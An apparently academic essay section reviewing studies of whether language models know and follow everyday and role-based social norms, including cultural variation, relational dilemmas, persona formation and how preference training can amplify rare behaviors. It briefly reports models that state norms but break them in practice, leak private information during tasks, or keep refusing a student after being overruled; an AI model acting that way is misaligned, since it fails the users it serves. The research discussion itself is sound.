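In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether four models could estimate how everyday norms vary around the world. They used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies, and asked the models to estimate the average ratings in each society.

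They measured two kinds of accuracy for each scenario. The first is whether the model's estimates vary across societies as much as the survey averages do. They divided the spread of the estimates by the spread of the survey averages, so a ratio of 1 means that the two vary equally. The second is whether the model identifies which societies are more accepting. They measured this with the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies.

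| Model | Spread between societies (model ÷ survey) | Correlation across societies, same scenario | Correlation across scenarios, same society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models understated the differences between societies in the survey by more than half. They also matched the pattern of those differences only weakly. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the average correlations only slightly, to between 0.26 and 0.40.

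The last column matters most for the skeptic's premise. Within a single society, the same models predicted quite accurately which behaviors people accept. A model can therefore be accurate overall but inaccurate along one dimension, because most of the variation in ratings comes from obvious contrasts between scenarios. For example, a model needs little information about a country to predict that shouting in anger is less welcome there than eating. Likewise, in the American result, a model could explain 89% of the variance between scenarios and still get the differences between relationships wrong, which only a test that isolates relationships would reveal.

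The models did better on some behaviors than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate on behaviors that survey participants tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity than in ordinary conduct, but they call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviors.

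If they are right, the skeptic's first and third premises are in tension, because the norms that people rarely put into words may be the ones least well recorded in text. These norms can still appear indirectly, in stories and reported conversations. Role norms also vary in how much people write about them. Teachers publish books on when to withhold an answer, for example, while very few people write down how long a friend should listen before changing the subject.

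The models may have done poorly because they have little information about particular societies or because the prompts failed to bring it out, and the study doesn't establish which. Prompting in the local language modestly raised the correlations, by 0.04 to 0.12 in the 16 societies tested. Another possible explanation is that the survey used convenience samples in which 70% of participants were students, but GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked specifically about university students.

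When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a related bias in research on moral values, where models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies. Someone in Vietnam who asks for advice about a quarrel with their mother-in-law, without saying where they live, may therefore get advice based on a rough idea of American families. Naming the country only partly solves the problem if the model's picture of that country is poor, though the skeptic could still call the original failure one of missing context.

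### Tests that vary the relationship

Some recent studies do change the relationship while keeping the rest of the situation fixed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas in which someone must decide whether to break a moral rule, such as whether to smuggle illegal medicine for a sick person. They then changed one feature at a time. In the relational version, the stranger in need becomes a family member or someone else close. Another version spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, and a third describes the suffering vividly. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a model chooses to break the rule in dilemma $x$, the effect of a change $v$ is

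$$p(v(x)) - p(x).$$

Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule under each change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so the relationship affects their judgments.

Relative to the other changes, a closer relationship affects people's judgments more than it affects the models'. In a survey of 132 people, a closer relationship raised the preference for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit consequences by 8.3. For the models, on average, the order was reversed. The models also tended to shift in different dilemmas than people did. Sauter and Schirmer took the model from each company that matched people best overall and compared its relational shifts with the human ones. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 70B. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so these figures are rough. Still, Claude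 Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that responded most strongly to emotional and relational changes, which suggests that a model can respond strongly to relationships without responding to them as people do.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies the closeness between the witness to a crime and the culprit, who is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crime also varies in seriousness, from shoving someone in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

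The models' answers to the first two questions differed. Every model had a median rate above 90% for judging that reporting is right, and closeness to the culprit made almost no difference. The models predicted much lower rates of people actually reporting, and these rates fell considerably as the culprit got closer. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini judged that it is right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that people wouldn't, citing loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend.

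The models evidently have information about relationships. It is harder to say whether they know role norms, because the predictions concern what people do, not what they owe each other. Perhaps the models ignore a duty of loyalty that most people recognize. Or they may have described human weakness accurately, since many people who would stay silent about a friend's burglary also think they ought to report it. Deciding between these readings would require asking people whether reporting is right at each level of closeness. The study's only human check was a pilot in which four annotators judged 80 cases.

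Both studies concern loyalty to someone close and offer little evidence about the duties that come with a role, such as a doctor's duty to a patient who is a stranger. Bangla forms of address provide a more concrete test. Speakers choose between several words for "you" according to age, rank and intimacy, and a wrong choice can insult someone. On *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 78.5% on forms of address and 67.8% on reasoning about kinship. The best model for kinship, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 92.5%, while the smallest Llama 3 model scored 31.9%. Larger models in the same family did better, so some of the smaller models' failures probably reflect a lack of knowledge that the larger ones have.

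Other researchers have studied situations in which norms conflict. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents stories in which a person can't meet the expectations of two roles at once, as when a tutor is also the student's older sister. To build the stories, the researchers had a language model write down what people expect of each role, such as that a grandparent will offer guidance based on life experience, and then checked the results. This method assumes that a model can list the norms of common roles, which is roughly the third premise, so the benchmark is better suited to testing which norm a model puts first than to testing that premise. *ZenGen* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that reduce norms to classifying actions as acceptable or not, and argues that a good test should make models balance competing norms within a relationship.

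The scheme from Earp and colleagues suggests that a fuller test would compare relationships that call for different functions, such as care or hierarchy, and check whether a model can identify what each relationship forbids as well as what it requires. It would also test how strong each expectation is, since a friend may reasonably refuse a favor that could be a firm duty for a parent. The wrongness ratings described in the last section already provide the human data for such a test.

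Testing a base model would show more directly than these studies do whether pretrained models know social norms. All 22 of Sauter and Schirmer's models had been instruction-tuned, and the six models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* were also finished products. Their answers can show what an assistant knows after all its training, but not how much of that knowledge came from pretraining.

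### From stating a norm to following it

Even if models have all the knowledge, the skeptic also needs them to use it, and success on a quiz doesn't establish that they will. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study by Strimling and colleagues, welcomes the result but objects to a popular summary by three of the researchers. According to the post, the summary conflated a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them, and the study measured only knowledge. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who draws a comparison with the examinations that selected officials in imperial China. Candidates had to write convincing essays about Confucian ethics, so the exams selected people who knew what the examiners wanted to read, whether or not they lived by those ethics.

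*PrivacyLens*, a benchmark from 2024, was an early demonstration of this gap in language models. It tested models with questions about whether sharing certain information would be appropriate, and with tasks to carry out for a user. Models that answered the questions correctly still leaked private information when they carried out the tasks. Privacy is close to role norms because whether it is acceptable to share a fact often depends on who is telling whom. A doctor may discuss a diagnosis with a colleague who is treating the same patient, but not with the patient's employer.

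More recently, *LoSoNA* (2026) tested whether models' replies in group chats respect each group's local norms. Across 38 scenarios, the models complied in 33.2% of cases on average. The best model under ordinary prompting, Claude Fable 5, complied in 47.4%. A prompt about adapting to the group's style made no difference, but one telling the models to pay attention to norms raised the average to 46.1%.

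The reminder greatly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which gained the most, but in some other models it disrupted replies that would have complied without it. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain may partly reflect a judge favoring replies like its own. The 38 scenarios cover 22 types of norm, and most types appear only once or twice, which is too few to tell which are hardest for models.

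Following a norm is easier when someone has stated it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the model controlling the robot a list of house rules. To test whether models that behave correctly are following the rules or just doing what most households would expect, it reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes and changed the scoring to match. A model that relied on those expectations would fail the reversed version. *LUDIUS* tested seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found cases in which models adjusted their behavior to the reversed rule. This agrees with the result discussed earlier from *Where Norms and References Collide*.

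Even what a model states depends on how it is asked. *SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) gave models about 1,500 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that Cheng and colleagues later used. Forum members had blamed the writer in 15.9% of the posts, but GPT-3.5 did so in 50.8%. One of the writers it blamed was a woman who hadn't helped an elderly man because she was vomiting blood at the time. When the same model had to summarize the story and then list the relevant actions on each side before giving a verdict, it blamed the writer in 24.0% of the posts. On a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts, its agreement with the forum rose from 51.8 to 63.0 out of 100. Since only the prompting had changed, at least part of the original failure came from how the model used what it had learned. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones probably need less help, but any test that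 uses only one prompt may still underestimate what a model knows.

The third question in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asks what the model itself would do ("Do you report it?"). The models' answers followed their judgments of what is right, not their predictions of what people do, so by this measure they follow the norms they state. But the question only asks for another statement and doesn't test behavior. A model can say it would report a friend without having to do it, just as it can say "a tutor shouldn't give away the answer" without having to refuse a student who wants it.

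### What could cause the gap

Suppose a school asks its math model whether tutors should give out final answers and gets the reply that they usually shouldn't. A student then types "What's the answer to question 4?", and the model gives the final answer. Preference training, which the critic will want to blame, is only one of several explanations that fit equally well.

The school's question may have helped the model by mentioning tutors and final answers, so that it only had to judge a norm someone else had brought up. The student's message mentions neither. A model might recognize a norm when it reads one but fail to recall it while working on a quadratic equation, and the improvement after a reminder in *LoSoNA* suggests that this happens.

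Alternatively, the norm may have influenced the model, but less than the student's request for the answer did, because the model has also learned to do what users ask. Similarly, an assistant writing an email for a user has a reason to be thorough and a reason to be discreet.

A simple model shows why a failure rate can't distinguish these two explanations. Let $a$ be the probability that the norm influences the model at all during a task, and $o$ the probability that something else outweighs it when it does. If the model always breaks the norm when the norm has no influence, the overall rate of violations is

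$$v = (1-a) + a\,o.$$

A model that breaks the norm in 30% of tasks could have $a = 0.7$ and $o = 0$, which means it fails to take the norm into account in those tasks and follows it in the rest. It could also have $a = 1$ and $o = 0.3$, which means it always takes the norm into account but gives priority to something else in those tasks. Both models would answer the school's question correctly every time, but a reminder would stop the violations only in the first.

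Even with the reminder in *LoSoNA*, 53.9% of replies broke the local norm. Either the models couldn't work out the norm from the conversation, or they gave it too little weight, or the reminder didn't bring it to mind.

Even if researchers knew that something had outweighed the norm, they would still have to find its source. Raters may have preferred complete answers, or the people who wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning may have answered every question in full. The cause could also be pretraining, because human text records both what people say about norms and what they do. A handbook for teachers advises them to give hints, while a homework forum contains thousands of threads in which a stranger posts the solution. A base model that has learned both would continue the handbook with advice about hints and the forum thread with the two roots. Because people state norms they don't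 follow, the model would do the same before it had received any feedback.

Given this possibility, the critic can't treat every gap as damage done by preference training. Pretraining isn't a reliable source of good conduct for the skeptic to point to, since a model that imitates people faithfully will also imitate their lapses. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, for example, the models' predictions showed they had learned that people ought to report a friend's burglary and also that they often don't.

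Sauter and Schirmer identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to sensitivity to context. By strengthening or weakening it, they could make the model respond more or less to changes in a dilemma without retraining. A model's knowledge of a relationship is therefore at least partly separate from how much the relationship influences its answer. They also noticed that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to context than older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but the companies' models differ in size, data and training methods all at once. Finding out which stage of training determines this sensitivity requires comparing the same model before and after each stage.

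## Whether norms between people apply when an AI fills the role

The tests described so far compare models with human judgments about how people should treat each other. In the first and third premises, the skeptic assumes that anyone who knows how a human tutor should answer the student also knows how an AI tutor should. Knowledge of human roles often does apply to AI. For example, anyone who knows how human tutors should behave can see that an AI tutor is wrong to insult a struggling student. But some of what people expect of a tutor or a friend may depend on that tutor or friend being human.

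### Authority and care

Earp and colleagues see reasons for and against applying the norms between people to AI systems in the same roles. Companies design AI systems for familiar roles, so people may well bring familiar expectations to them. Whether the role is filled by a human or an AI, it seems natural to give orders to an assistant and out of place to flirt with a teacher. But AI systems differ from people in ways that affect which of the four relationship functions they can serve. Earp and colleagues assume that current and near-future systems have no conscious experience, and so no welfare. They also distinguish what a system is from what users believe or pretend about it, since people might obey an AI that has no real authority over them.

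Earp and colleagues' main example of authority is an AI teacher that explains things well, slows down when students look confused, and then tells the class to hand in its homework. They leave open whether the students would be obliged to comply. If authority requires the ability to take moral responsibility for one's decisions, and AI systems lack that ability, then the instruction is like a small child's orders to her older siblings, who may play along but don't have to. Earp and colleagues do expect that people may start to defer to a consistently competent system, even if nobody has formally put it in charge.

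This matters for the student who asks for the answer to question 4. A tutor who withholds it is overruling the student's request for the student's own good, and a human tutor's authority to do that comes partly from the role. An AI tutor in a school could withhold the answer on the school's behalf, under a rule made by a responsible teacher. When a student opens a general chatbot at home and asks it to act as a tutor, no teacher has made such a rule. If that student later says "forget the hints, just tell me", a chatbot that keeps refusing is harder to defend than a human tutor who does the same. Under the human norm, the chatbot should still offer a hint, but that norm may be a poor guide to how long an AI should insist on it.

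Friendship raises a different problem because friends respond to each other's needs and care about each other's welfare for its own sake. An AI companion, on the assumption above, has no welfare for the user to care about, and its caring behavior lasts only as long as its provider maintains it. The companion app Replika stopped reciprocating sexual advances after a software update, and some users reported that the change had harmed them.

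Earp and colleagues think this leaves designers with a dilemma. If an AI friend keeps reminding users that its behavior depends on a company's choices, they may feel it doesn't really care about them. If it plays this down, they may believe it has their best interests at heart and confide more than they otherwise would. Knowing how a human friend should behave doesn't resolve the dilemma, because human friends don't face this choice.

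A remark that is fine from a person can also be wrong from an AI. "I missed you this week" is warm when a friend says it. From an AI companion without feelings, it is false, and it may keep a lonely user paying for a subscription. Earp and colleagues imagine an AI tutor that reports growing frustration with a student's slow progress, perhaps to make the student try harder. A human tutor who said this might simply be honest. A model could therefore learn which remarks suit friends and tutors and still make some that an AI shouldn't.

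The company that provides the AI complicates nearly every relationship in which an AI fills a human role. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny to care for their child under a paid contract. But caring parents would prepare the child for the nanny's departure, while a company has no such built-in concern and often profits when users keep coming back. The comparison with human roles works better for nurses and therapists, because people already expect to pay them.

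Human norms can also be too lenient for an AI. A friend who goes to bed at midnight instead of explaining quadratics has done nothing wrong, because people need sleep. An AI tutor doesn't tire, so needing sleep would be an absurd excuse. Earp and colleagues worry that people who get used to endless patience from AI may become less forgiving of each other.

### What people expect of AI in familiar roles

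Expectations might differ for these reasons. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested whether they do by surveying 432 US adults about seven relationships, including teacher and student, close friends, and mental health provider and patient. Some participants read about two humans and others about a human and a superintelligent AI, in a world ten years from now. They rated how much each party should or should not behave in line with care, hierarchy, transaction and mating.

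No function or relationship carried over completely from human pairs to human-AI pairs. Participants who read about two humans strongly endorsed care between friends and romance between partners, but those who read about a human and an AI often resisted applying these norms. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, including those in which the human would normally be the subordinate. For example, they thought a human student and an AI teacher should have equal authority.

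Some expectations barely changed when an AI filled the role. The researchers compared the two sets of answers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 0.08 for romantic behavior between teacher and student, because people ruled this out whether or not the teacher was human. It was 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant.

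The finding about teachers counts against the skeptic's view. A model that had learned that human teachers have much more authority than students would give an AI teacher more authority than these participants would. But Reinecke and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and people may be warier of a superintelligent teacher than of an AI math tutor on a school laptop. The ratings are also quite general. Someone could think a student and an AI teacher should have equal authority and still want the AI to start with a hint, as long as the student can ask for the full solution.

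Economic games provide more specific judgments, though about a much narrower kind of behavior. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK about the Dictator Game, in which one person divides £10 with another who has no say. Half judged splits that a person had chosen, and half judged the same splits when the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Each participant rated all 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving the whole £10, on a scale coded from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so they had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

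Both groups rated the equal split the most appropriate. However, participants rated the model's choice lower than the person's for eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, where the mean was 0.196 lower, less than a third of the distance between neighboring answers on the scale. The difference was larger for selfish splits (Cliff's delta of −0.163) than for generous ones (−0.047). Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to give higher ratings.

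Participants rated even an equal split lower when a machine chose it, although the recipient gets £5 either way, so they apparently objected in part to a machine making the decision at all. Ratings dropped more for selfish splits, which fits a suspicion Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, that people delegate to machines to escape blame for a stingy offer.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged the Ultimatum Game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. The researchers found no significant difference overall in how appropriate people thought it was for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf and for that person to reject it. They had expected people to find the model's rejection less appropriate. People found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but only when the offer gave the recipient more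 than half. They judged the rejection of unfair offers about the same whether the offer came from a model or a person.

People were less comfortable with a model dividing money than with a person doing it, but they didn't mind a model enforcing fairness. This may seem to conflict with the reluctance to give an AI teacher authority. The findings may differ because the model in the games acts for a person, who remains responsible, whereas Reinecke and colleagues asked about an AI that is itself a party to the relationship. If so, people might more readily accept an AI tutor that enforces a school's rule against giving out answers than one that makes up the rule.

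The Dictator Game result supports the skeptic's view more than the survey does. A model that had learned only the human norm would choose the equal split, which was also the best choice for a machine. Its only error would be in predicting how well people receive that choice. But a single division of money between strangers doesn't involve authority or affection, where the survey found the clearest differences.

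### Whether the assistant is a new role

Tutors and friends have human counterparts, but a model often has no instruction to be either and answers simply as an AI assistant. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) traces this character to a starting point that left most of it unspecified. In later discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist wrote that either people chose most of the assistant's noticeable traits early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or models produced them while filling in unspecified details. He parodies developers who set out to build a service for typing questions into, like Google, and were then surprised when users formed relationships with it.

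On this view, a model could learn a great deal about tutors from books and forums that predate chatbots, but very little about what an AI assistant owes its user, because no AI assistant had existed yet. A blog post, *llms roleplay characters*, describes the first proper chatbot as having "literally no training data" about its own character. According to the post, most companies listed the behavior they wanted, such as being cheerful, helpful and never bad for the company's image, and left the base model to infer what kind of person acts like that. The result was apparently a character that always talks in a customer service voice.

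But customer service is an old human job, so the skeptic could reply that models may compose the assistant from roles they already know, such as adviser, clerk and teacher. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

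Some of their evidence comes from inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that appears to encode the Assistant and the character types it draws on. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human characters along this direction, and that the direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent such people. We would not expect to find so much of the assistant character in a model never trained to be an assistant if that character were entirely new.

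Inheriting norms from human roles can also cause mistakes. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and offered to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and tie. Such an offer is good service from a human shopkeeper, but the model could not have followed through.

An AI assistant's character also has sources other than people. Marks and colleagues note that representations of chatbots such as Alexa are active when models answer users, and that a model trained to present itself as an AI may draw on fictional AIs like HAL 9000. They accept that some traits they want in an assistant, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off, are rare in both people and fiction, so they propose writing suitable characters into the training data. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on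 statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Text can therefore establish a norm for a role that no human has held, but someone first has to decide what the norm should be.

nostalgebraist also wants developers to write the character deliberately, starting from the kind of relationship they want people to have with it. The two accounts therefore disagree less about what to do than about how much the models already had to work with, and Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

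Even if they are right, composing an assistant's role from familiar ones doesn't settle what it should do when those roles conflict. A clerk would hand over the two roots because the student asked for them. An adviser might ask what they were for, and a teacher would offer a hint. The assistant has a precedent for each response. Human text probably contains no ranking of them, since no person has ever done all these jobs at once for anyone who asked. The ranking has to come from developers, raters or the people who use the system.

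### Norms that are still forming

Those people may not have made up their minds. Even long-established roles change. Earp and colleagues point out that patients once expected a doctor to decide for them, but many now expect to share the decision. Expectations of AI tutors and companions are much newer and could change faster. A model's knowledge, however, comes from text that people wrote before its training ended.

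Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine a related problem with a mathematical model. Each user has values $V$ and a personal assistant with its own estimate of them, $M$. At each step the estimate moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values:

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t)$$

Users adjust to changing social conditions $E$ with strength $w$, but the assistant also pulls them towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$. Suppose that conditions change by a constant amount $v$ per step, and leave out random exploration and influence from other people. The estimate then settles $v/\lambda$ behind the user, and the user settles behind conditions by

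$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $w = 0.1$ and no influence from the assistant, the user is 10 steps behind. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, the user is 20 steps behind, or 60 if the assistant updates five times more slowly. An out-of-date assistant can therefore hold back its users. Tomašev and colleagues assume this influence instead of measuring it, and their model concerns a user's values in general, not role norms. But if students learn what to expect of an AI tutor partly from the tutors they use, a tutor that keeps to an older norm could similarly delay the adoption of a better one.

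The skeptic can answer that raters comparing two chatbot replies can apply their current expectations of AI, including ones that appear nowhere in older text. For example, a rater who thinks that students should have an equal say might prefer a hint that comes with an offer of the full solution. Human feedback could then add something that pretraining lacks, but only if raters roughly agree, and they may not agree on a norm that is still forming. If they split evenly, the reward model learns to score the two replies about the same, and the assistant's behavior will depend on its earlier training or on something irrelevant, such as which reply is longer.

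Knowledge of human roles is still a good starting point for a model. It is enough for the model to rule out the insulting tutor and pick the equal split. But a model could know those roles perfectly, have all the context and memory it needs, and still claim an authority that people don't want an AI teacher to have. This would be a case of missing knowledge, in the sense used earlier. Yet the model's answer would count as correct on a test scored against judgments about human teachers.

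## How preference training can keep or override what a model knows

According to the skeptic's fourth premise, preference training preserves what a model has learned about social roles, such as what people expect of a human or AI tutor, both in what the model knows and in how it replies. Some evidence supports this, since leanings from pretraining persist long after developers train models on comparisons. But the mathematics of preference training shows that biased scores can also make a rare lapse from those expectations common. Whether this happens depends on how rare the lapse was at the start, how much the scores favor it and how strongly training optimizes for the scores.

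### Leanings that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to produce scores instead of text, so the reward model may keep the original model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, looked for such biases in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

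Each model scored single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words were then sorted using a psychology dictionary that separates words about agency, or an individual's goals ("freedom", "success"), from words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

Across 27 phrasings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing ever, so the scores seem to reflect what the words mean. The difference was medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

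These ten models came from several developers who used different data. To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference.

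Some gaps lasted longer. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's leanings too. But Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and training more of the weights might have erased more of the differences.

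The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not yet been trained on feedback, showed the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words. Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant in two ways. The penalty in the training formula keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and the reward model that scores its replies also has leanings from pretraining.

This gives the skeptic only limited support, because a leaning towards "love" or "freedom" is not knowledge of a role norm. The questions name no relationship, and the leaning doesn't determine what a tutor should do. A tutor who valued freedom might either let the student skip the exercise or insist on teaching the method so that the student no longer needs a tutor.

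The team used a second dictionary, which is a little closer to role norms because it includes care and authority. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. However, the pattern for authority didn't reverse on the negative questions as it should have.

The method can detect only leanings on which the models differ. A norm that Llama and Gemma both learned might survive training equally well but not appear in these results. The study did find that a difference between the two companies' pretraining survived, although no rater had asked for it.

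### The balance between honesty and kindness

Research on polite speech is more relevant to role norms, because friends sometimes have to choose between being candid and being comforting. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenarios. In one, someone has baked a cake and asks a person who knows about baking how it tasted. The prompt gives the real opinion of the person asked, from one to five stars. The model then chooses what that person would say from four descriptive words and their negations.

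To interpret the choices, the researchers used a model of human politeness from cognitive science. It treats the speaker as weighing three goals when choosing a remark $u$ about something that deserves $s$ stars:

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)\big]\Big)$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how good the remark makes the listener feel. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ set how much each goal matters, and $\alpha$ determines how consistently the speaker picks the best option. In the original experiments, people who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to call a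 one-star cake something like "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights repeatedly while they trained open models on preferences. They used all eight combinations of two starting models (a Qwen and a Llama), two sets of comparisons, and two training methods. One set of comparisons, UltraFeedback, is synthetic and emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions. The other, from Anthropic, records human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were PPO, which relies on a reward model, and DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

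The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on information, while those trained on Anthropic's data put more on making the listener feel good. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the comparisons. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama did, and the two profiles didn't converge when both models were trained on the same comparisons.

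The one exception was the estimate of how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear, on a scale from 0 to 1. With PPO, all four combinations ended near 0.7, whereas with DPO, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama kept a more even balance. Every PPO run used the same reward model, which may be why the results converged. If so, a shared reward model can override at least one difference between starting models.

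The study also can't show how much of what persisted came from human text, because it started from instruction-tuned models that their companies had already trained further after pretraining. The scenarios don't vary the relationship, so a model could keep a stable balance between honesty and kindness while treating a friend, a pupil and a customer alike.

### How scores change behavior

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how far preference training moves a model from its starting behavior. They begin with the training objective described earlier, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is convenient to write $k = 1/\beta$ for the optimization pressure, so that a larger $k$ means stronger training. For a given prompt $x$, the best possible model under this objective is

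$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}.$$

To see why, note that the objective for any model $\pi$ can be rearranged into

$$\frac{1}{k}\log Z - \frac{1}{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_k\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi_k$. Training therefore reweights the responses that the starting model would have written. It multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

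Now let $g(y)$ measure some behavior, such as 1 if a tutor gives away the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ after training is the old average of $g\,e^{kr}$ divided by $Z$, where $Z$ is itself the old average of $e^{kr}$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{k\,r}\big)}{Z}.$$

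The behavior becomes more common if, among the responses the starting model would write, those with the behavior have a larger average factor $e^{kr}$ than those without it. Otherwise it becomes less common or stays the same. When the pressure is weak, the factor is approximately $1 + kr$, so we only need to check whether responses with the behavior score higher on average.

The result holds for any measurable behavior. It also implies that this kind of training can't make a model produce a response that had zero probability before training.

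For a behavior that is either present or absent, the change takes a simpler form. If the starting rate is $p$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average factors for responses with and without the behavior, the change is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never shows the behavior. Shapira and colleagues conclude that starting with a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, "effectively eliminates" the amplification. By the same reasoning, a model that has firmly learned a tutor's norms from human text should keep them even if the reward model favors full answers. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the fourth premise.

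### How much pressure a firm prior can withstand

The protection has a limit, which a simple example shows. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to every reply in which a tutor gives away the answer, and 0 to every hint. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to raters who choose the full answer about 73% of the time. The odds of a violation after training are then

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{k}.$$

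| Violation rate before training | After, $k=1$ | After, $k=5$ | After, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
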